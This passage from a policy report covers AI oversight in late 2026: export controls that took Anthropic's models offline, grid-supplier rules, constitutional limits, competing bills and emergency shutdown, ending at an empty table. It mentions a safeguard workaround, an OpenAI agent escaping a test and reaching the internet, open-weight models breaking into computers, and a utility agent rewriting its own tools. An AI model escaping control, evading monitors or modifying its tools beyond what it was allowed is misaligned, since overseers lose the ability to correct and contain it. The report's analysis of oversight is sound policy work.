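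The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who do this may face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the president can't do so just by hosting the signing.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials who will coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members keep the powers of their own agencies, so the FTC can still investigate a developer, but the group itself can't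 issue orders to developers. Crowell & Moring cite reports that it will deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

Clayton has said that the group will examine existing law and what Congress could do. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he cited finance as an example, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. The comparison leaves out that bank regulators had leverage, because statutes let them examine a bank's books and penalise it, while nobody has comparable powers over an AI developer.

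### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, his administration took a much more forceful step. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

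Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary system. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. The dispute was about a way around the model's safeguards that was discovered later. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

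The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

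How far the act reaches depends on what counts as an export:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack arguably count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a complete ban needs the further claim that the company's filters don't work.
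- **Use over the internet.** Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to them.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that developers now need the government's permission to release a leading model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This supports the claim as a description of what happened, but the claim overstates the law. The letter concerned foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving an American utility throughout. Export law is therefore a poor remedy for a faulty AI agent in a US control room, even though it can take a model offline for 18 days.

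### Why rules for utilities don't bind their suppliers

Utilities already have binding security rules. Under the Federal Power Act, the standards that NERC writes and FERC approves apply to the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a violation can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day. A company that only sells software to a utility is not a user, owner or operator, so the standards do not apply to it.

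NERC tries to influence suppliers through their customers. One of its standards, CIP-013, requires utilities to plan for cyber risks in the products they buy, for instance by arranging for suppliers to report security flaws. But the standard expressly does not cover the terms of the contract or whether the supplier keeps to them. If an AI agent opens the wrong breaker, NERC can penalise the utility. The developer has no obligations to NERC, and its obligations to the utility depend on their contract.

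It makes sense to put the duty on the utility, because it knows its equipment and decides what the agent's account may do. In the Amazon outage, the fault that Amazon admits to was in permissions of this kind. The arrangement works less well for faults inside the model, because a utility can't inspect the training of a model that runs on the developer's computers, and a small utility is unlikely to persuade a company like OpenAI to change its standard contract.

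Data centres complicate this division because some AI developers own large ones. NERC's draft standards for computational loads would impose duties on such a company as a consumer of electricity, but none concerning the models running in its data centres.

Trump's order of 26 August 2026, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), lets the Secretary of Energy block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment if a hostile government could control the supplier and the purchase poses an undue risk. This equipment includes programmable logic controllers, protective relays, large batteries and the uninterruptible power supplies of critical infrastructure. The secretary can also order utilities to isolate or replace equipment already installed. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats.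 Implementing rules are due within 120 days, by 24 December.

The order covers software, remote access and updates connected with this equipment, so it could apply to an AI model built into a Chinese controller. Whether it covers a general-purpose model that a utility downloads and runs on an ordinary server is less clear, because the order excludes items with wider uses unrelated to the threat it describes. The order would not normally cover an American-made model, even if the model performed badly.

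### What the government can find out

Testing a model shows only how it responds to the test, not what happened during training, which alarms the developer's monitors raised, or how earlier versions behaved inside the company. OpenAI's security staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a government tester with access only to the finished models would not have known about them.

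The government does have some ways to compel disclosure. The FTC can order companies to file written reports on their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, and in 2025 it ordered reports from several companies whose chatbots act as companions. Prosecutors can obtain search warrants, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. These methods suit investigations that last months, but would be of little use in the week when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

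The executive's power over AI developers also depends partly on how much authority each president claims under existing law. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Critics argued that Congress had not meant the act for routine supervision of software. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, so the courts never had to settle the question.

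The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many AI models could attract attackers. Developers would have more reason to share their records if the government could show that it kept those records secure.

### Staff and money at CAISI and CISA

CAISI is much smaller than the companies it tests. Congress made up to $10 million available to it for fiscal year 2026. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the full amount would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Testing each major new model would occupy several of them, and the companies can outbid the government for anyone with the right skills.

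CISA has a far larger budget but a much wider job. MeriTalk reports that a Senate proposal from November would give it about $2.68 billion for fiscal year 2027, around $77 million (3%) more than in 2026. The proposal includes more than $60 million for filling critical posts, enough for about 300 people if each cost $200,000. CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and lost roughly 1,000 that year, so the money would replace less than a third of those lost.

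The Senate's proposal also calls for a cybersecurity adviser in every state. The United States has around 3,000 electric utilities, so each adviser would have an average of about 60 to help, as well as hospitals and water systems. At least $5 million would go to AI-assisted security tests for civilian agencies.

CISA can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, but its guidance to utilities is only advice, and more staff would not give it the authority to regulate the grid. It also has an unusual power relevant to the attacks on Siemens PLCs. If it finds a vulnerable industrial device exposed to the internet, it can issue a subpoena to learn who owns it. It can then warn the owner, but the owner does not have to act.

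The June order gave several agencies new work without new money. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA for software flaws found by AI, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for this. The NSA is a sensible choice for the tests in the order because it has classified resources and considerable skill in cyberattacks. Its staff may not know how an agent might mishandle a substation, though, and the Department of Energy's laboratories are better equipped for that.

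### Foreign developers and downloadable models

The letter to Anthropic worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. If a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer does not affect copies that others have downloaded. This matters particularly for misuse because some open-weight models in Palisade's tests could already break into other computers.

Existing export rules also mostly exempt software that anyone can obtain freely. The Commerce Department could try to narrow that exemption for model weights, but it would face a constitutional challenge, and Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs. IEEPA separately exempts "informational materials", which a court might interpret to include published weights.

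American law has more influence over physical goods. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips for training, and the United States can restrict who buys them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close a gap in these controls that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The roundup also reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. Chip controls can slow the training of future models, but they do little to limit the use of a finished model, which needs much less computing to run than to train.

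For infrastructure, it may be more practical to regulate American users of AI than its developers. A rule barring utilities from connecting untested models to their controls would apply equally to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and an anonymous programmer. It would reduce accidents but would not affect attackers. The June order addresses attackers through criminal law, directing prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This helps only if the police can identify and arrest the attackers.

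### Constitutional objections

**Code as speech.** In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and told him he needed a licence. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed and found the licensing rules to be a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suppose.

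A developer could still argue that weights are a kind of code, and that requiring a licence to publish them amounts to requiring a licence to speak. One reply is that code also does things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Another reply is that weights communicate little to a human reader, although researchers do learn from studying them.

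The strength of the objection depends on what the law forbids. A rule against connecting an untested agent to a SCADA server concerns conduct, so *Bernstein* would hardly affect it. A ban on publishing weights would be the most vulnerable. Compulsory testing before release falls between the two, and its fate in court could depend on the procedure. The judges in *Bernstein* objected in 1999 that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and little supervision by courts. Congress could meet those objections with published criteria, a fixed period for review and a quick appeal. Nobody outside the dispute could tell whether the letter to Anthropic provided for any of these.

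The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four, and refused to add hotels: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers face few federal rules, so they would also have a strong argument that the exception does not cover them.

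A Fourth Amendment objection delays an inspection more than it prevents one. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the company under a neutral plan. For records, *Patel* requires only that the company be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. A delay of a few days could matter if an AI agent overwrites its memory, so a duty to preserve logs might be more useful to an inspector than the right to arrive unannounced.

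A president who tried to use an old statute to create a general licensing system for AI, without clear authorisation from Congress, would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026, it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, although the act lets him "regulate" imports.

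The government can answer that some existing statutes are quite clear and that judges are usually reluctant to overrule the president on national security. This argument is stronger for the August order than it would be for an order against American models, because blocking a purchase from a hostile country is close to what Congress wrote IEEPA for. Congress could also remove this objection by passing a law, which it could not do for the objections about speech and searches.

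### What Congress could add

| Subject | What the executive can do today | What Congress could grant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Ask for access | Require access, within a fixed period |
| Dangerous models | Restrict foreign access through export law | Let an agency block a release on published grounds, with an appeal |
| Records | Use warrants, subpoenas and FTC orders in particular cases | Require developers to keep logs, report incidents and admit inspectors |
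| AI suppliers to utilities | Regulate the utility, or block certain foreign equipment | Give suppliers duties of their own |
| Models from abroad | Control chips and the government's own purchases | Extend export law to remote use, and restrict use in US infrastructure |

Members of Congress have introduced bills on several of these subjects. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if they all supported a bill. Some Republicans support limits on AI, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers haven't agreed on the main ideas or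 on whether a federal law should override the states' rules.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to cooperation from developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for review. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Voluntary tests can also change as quickly as the models do. If Congress had written a test into law in 2024, that test would probably have missed hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board. Delaying a new model also hurts defenders, since utilities can use it to find flaws in their own software.

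Giving a president power over particular companies is also risky. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, and some observers suspected that the June letter was further punishment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports letting the government block dangerous models, but he wants protection against political favouritism.

Critics reply that the companies most in need of testing may be the ones that decline it. If six developers each have a 90% chance of submitting their next model, and they decide independently, the chance that all six submit is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. Competition could lower that chance, because a developer that skips the review can release its model sooner. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory testing, says private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. Nat Purser of the AI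 Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

The critics have the better argument about models that a company uses only internally, because neither the June order nor the accord gives the government a way to see them. Their case is weaker for ordinary accidents at a utility, because a 30-day test of a model, whether compulsory or voluntary, would not reveal that an engineer had given an agent the wrong permissions.

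Compulsory testing adds little except paperwork when a company and the government agree about a danger, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens when they don't. The voluntary framework had no procedure for settling their dispute over Fable 5, and the administration turned to a law Congress had written for exports. CEPA concludes that voluntary frameworks may need some coercive power behind them. A supporter of voluntary testing could accept that and still oppose licensing every model, if Congress limited the power to serious dangers and let the company appeal to a court.

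## Ways to organise oversight of AI software

The dispute over Fable 5 was about who has the final say when a developer and the government disagree. An oversight system also needs someone to write the rules, inspect the developers and pay for the inspections. Governments and companies have adopted or proposed five main designs.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who pays | What triggers action | Penalty |
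|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls with outside auditors, as in the September accord | The companies | An internal team and an auditor | The company | A scheduled audit | Bad publicity, or an FTC suit over false claims |
| Review before release, as in the American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | The NSA | Taxpayers | A planned release or substantial modification | The company can't release the model |
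| An industry body under a federal regulator, as with NERC and FERC | The industry body, with the regulator's approval | The body's regional partners | Electricity customers, through fees | An audit, a disturbance or a company's own report | Fines of over $1 million a day |
| State laws | State legislatures | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois | Taxpayers and the companies | An incident or a missed duty | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
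| A public regulator, as in the EU | EU legislators and the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Taxpayers | An incident, a warning from experts or the regulator's own suspicion | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

### Company controls with outside auditors

An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers are considering compulsory audits and looking for a way to avoid this conflict of interest.

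Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The signatories of the September accord could set up a similar fund without waiting for Congress.

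A pollution auditor, however, has a legal limit to measure against. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Under the accord, the companies set that standard themselves. Supporters can reply that the companies know their own systems best and can tighten a control within days.

Giving evaluators closer access to AI companies would also help. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). An evaluator working inside a company could notice that it had switched off a monitor, while one who visited once a year might never find out.

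### Government review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again after any substantial modification. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In most cases the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

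The main objection is delay, since the NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more. Under the bill, the developer may go ahead if the government doesn't finish in time, but an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through by default. If ten developers each released two models and made four substantial modifications a year, the NSA would have 60 reviews a year. About five would be under way at any time, or ten if it always used the extension.

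The public also learns little from a review by an intelligence agency. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because people could learn to hack from a published test of hacking skills. A court could still check the agency's decisions. A draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

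Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the companies themselves. Under the framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Fees would pay for a new authority to supervise the companies. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

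### An industry body under a federal regulator

NERC began as a voluntary organisation after a large blackout in 1965. Its standards became binding only in 2007, after the 2003 blackout had persuaded Congress to act. A NERC standard normally goes through six steps:

1. Someone submits a request for a standard. For data centres, a NERC working group prepared the ground in March 2026 with a paper that called the existing standards "inadequate", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026).
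2. A team of specialists, mostly from the industry, writes a draft, and NERC publishes it for comment, usually for 45 days.
3. The industry votes in up to ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers.
4. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
5. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can't rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject, as it did for computational loads in July.
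6. The standard takes effect after a transition period, often of a year or more.

A standard passes the vote if

$$\frac{\sum_s w_s a_s}{\sum_s w_s} \ge \frac{2}{3},$$

where $a_s$ is the share of group $s$ that votes in favour and $w_s$ is the group's weight, which is 1 unless fewer than ten members vote. Suppose ten groups have equal weight, seven of them vote 90% in favour and three vote unanimously against. The result is 0.63, and the standard fails. Companies that would have to obey a rule can therefore block it, which is how capture would happen in this design.

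FERC's orders limit that power. If the industry keeps voting down a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can use a special procedure to get it passed. The board used this procedure in 2024 for a ride-through standard covering solar, wind and battery plants.

The process can be very slow. FERC ordered the standard on suppliers' cyber risks, CIP-013, in July 2016. NERC submitted it in September 2017, FERC approved it in October 2018, and it took effect in October 2020. That is more than four years after the order, about as long as ChatGPT had been public by December 2026. But NERC can move faster under pressure. After gunmen shot at a substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and the standard took effect about 19 months after FERC's order.

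Six regional organisations enforce the standards by auditing utilities, which also report their own violations. The regional organisation proposes a penalty, the utility can contest it, and NERC files the result with FERC. The penalty stands after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it.

Congress would have to create such a body for AI developers. The companies that signed the accord already meet to set standards, but no regulator approves them. They also have less reason than utilities to police one another. A utility can lose power because of a neighbour's mistake, so it benefits directly from strict rules for the neighbour. An AI developer may gain customers when a competitor has an accident, although a serious accident could bring tougher rules for all developers.

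### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, finds that the three states' laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations.

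Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California may follow. It recently passed laws that create a framework for independent verifiers and a public register of AI auditors. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and use. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. No other design described here would limit self-modification so directly.

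### A public regulator with powers to inspect and fine

The EU's AI Act has two parts that matter for infrastructure. One covers general-purpose models and places the heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

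The other part covers high-risk uses, including AI systems that serve as safety components in supplying electricity or running critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers will have to test these systems, build in logging and allow for human oversight. EU legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027.

The act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A supplier of a high-risk system will have to report such a disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents. Because the disruption must be irreversible, a power cut caused by an AI system but otherwise similar to the one in Ukraine in 2015, which ended within six hours, might not count as a serious incident unless it also injured people or seriously damaged property. Overseers need reports of these smaller failures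 if they want early warning of larger ones.

Businesses complain about the cost of complying, and legislators responded with the postponement. But the heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to a few large developers, for which testing and documentation cost little compared with training.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), combines several of these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sorts the developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower ones.

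| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
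| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The companies would still choose and pay their auditors, but could not make payment depend on the findings. Companies and auditors could not have a financial interest in each other.

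The bill gives the verifier a standard to apply. Protection against catastrophe is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In symbols,

$$B > \sum_i p_i L_i,$$

where $B$ is the expected benefit and $p_i$ is the probability of a catastrophe with loss $L_i$. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion would meet this standard even if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

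Verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This removes one of the usual reasons for an inspector to be careful, though few organisations could insure themselves against a catastrophe. The bill relies instead on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence, including when models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress could update a test written into law.

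Each violation of the American bill would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a single continuing violation would take more than three years to reach $1.2 billion, the EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The Secretary of Commerce could also temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition suits blackouts poorly because much of their cost is lost production, which may not count as property damage. The definition also covers only certain causes, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model that evades control. It does not cover a mistake by an AI agent that has permission to run a power station.

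None of this would happen quickly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August, and the largest developers would have at least a year from the first licence to hire a verifier.

### Whether federal rules should override state law

A June draft of the bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July version would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, such as utilities.

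Supporters want developers to have one set of rules. Schruers points out that states may define the same product differently, which is particularly expensive for small companies. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of those in 2025 alone. It is therefore of little use for judging the benefit of overriding three laws on frontier models.

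Opponents fear that the federal rules would fall behind the technology and that states would be unable to act. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from both parties, across 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

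The opponents seem to be winning. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving stricter laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill text has not followed. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

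A federal floor would leave developers with some of the variation between state laws that they complain about. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter, a difficulty raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It is harder to compare a state rule that requires an annual audit by an auditor the state chooses with a federal rule that requires two reports a year from a verifier the company chooses.

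None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the American AI Security Act was also in committee. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was only an outline. It called for compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Senator Mark Warner has given the same name to a different proposal, for tests led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

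### Three hard cases

Rules for ordinary product releases are fairly easy to write. These three cases are harder because the dangerous software in each is not a product that a developer is about to release.

| Design | An unreleased model escapes a company test | Someone abroad alters a downloadable model | A utility's agent rewrites its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Covered if auditors see internal tests | Not covered | Not covered |
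| Review before release | Not covered | Original only, if its developer submits it | Not covered |
| NERC under FERC | Not covered | Covered only when a utility uses it | Covered on important control systems |
| State laws | Partly covered | Not covered in practice | Not covered by the three laws |
| EU regulator | Unclear | Covered in part if someone offers it in the EU | Covered from December 2027 if it is a safety component |
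| FRONTIER Act | Covered | Original only | Not covered |

The Hugging Face incident is the obvious example of an escaped model. California's SB 53, in its 2025 form, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act has neither limit on reporting a loss of control.

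It might still have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, well within the 72-hour deadline. An earlier report would have been more useful. One of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by the end of May, and if that counted as a loss of control, a report could have reached the government about six weeks before the attack. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the deadline runs only from when a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so it would not start if staff overlooked the signs, as they did at OpenAI.

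The EU's AI law may not cover a model that a company never means to sell, because it mostly concerns models that companies put on the market and makes exceptions for research.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and a programmer in another country retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment, so an American developer would have to consider this danger before publishing. The programmer, however, is beyond an American regulator's practical reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

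Such a model is easier to regulate through rules for its users, though attackers would ignore them. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 1 October with the Republican Nick LaLota, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices. The act would not apply to private utilities, but NERC could write a standard that did.

The utility's forecasting agent, which rewrites its tools between March and June, falls outside most of the oversight designs because the developer's model hasn't changed. An existing NERC standard, CIP-010, comes closest to covering it. Under this standard, utilities must keep a record of the software on their important control systems and authorise changes to it. On the most critical systems, they must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

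If an agent wrote a new tool every day, the utility could not keep up with this procedure unless it approved a range of changes in advance. The EU's law allows such advance approval, so a high-risk system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that its supplier specified in the original one. But neither set of rules may cover a forecasting agent on the office network, even if operators rely on its forecasts to run the grid, because it may not count as part of a control system under NERC's standards or as a safety component under the EU's law.

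### Accident investigators and international warnings

All five designs would work better with a separate body whose only job is to find the causes of accidents. The United States has one for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It can demand records and examine wreckage, but it doesn't write rules or impose fines. This separation matters because a regulator that investigates an accident may have to find fault with its own rules. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually contribute their expertise to the investigation, but only the board decides the probable cause.

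An AI equivalent could have demanded the material that METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover, such as evidence of how the agents' behaviour arose in training. It could also have copied L3Harris's logs after the air-traffic failure. The Department of Homeland Security created a review board for serious cyber incidents in 2022, but the board could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through contacts in industry and government. This would work much less well than having a legal right to the logs.

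Companies may object that an investigator would expose trade secrets and give plaintiffs material for lawsuits. The investigator could protect trade secrets by publishing only its recommendations and the cause of the incident. American law already addresses the lawsuit problem in transport by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. Speed is a greater difficulty, because the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The NTSB issues urgent recommendations earlier, and an AI investigator would have to rely on these more heavily.

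Some incidents will also cross borders, since an agent in one country can break into servers in another within minutes. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them.

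A similar warning about AI agents would have to go out before anyone had established the cause. It would need to list the systems the agents had entered, the passwords they might hold and how to recognise them. Governments may hesitate to give a rival this information, because it also reveals their own weaknesses. They could start with a narrower duty to warn the owners of affected power grids and data centres, without saying how the agents got in.

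## Stopping an AI system in an emergency

A utility that receives a warning about a dangerous AI agent has to decide what to switch off. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch turns them off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). "Kill switch" can refer to at least five different actions. The table gives rough times for them, counted from when someone decides to act.

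| Action | Who can take it today | Time needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
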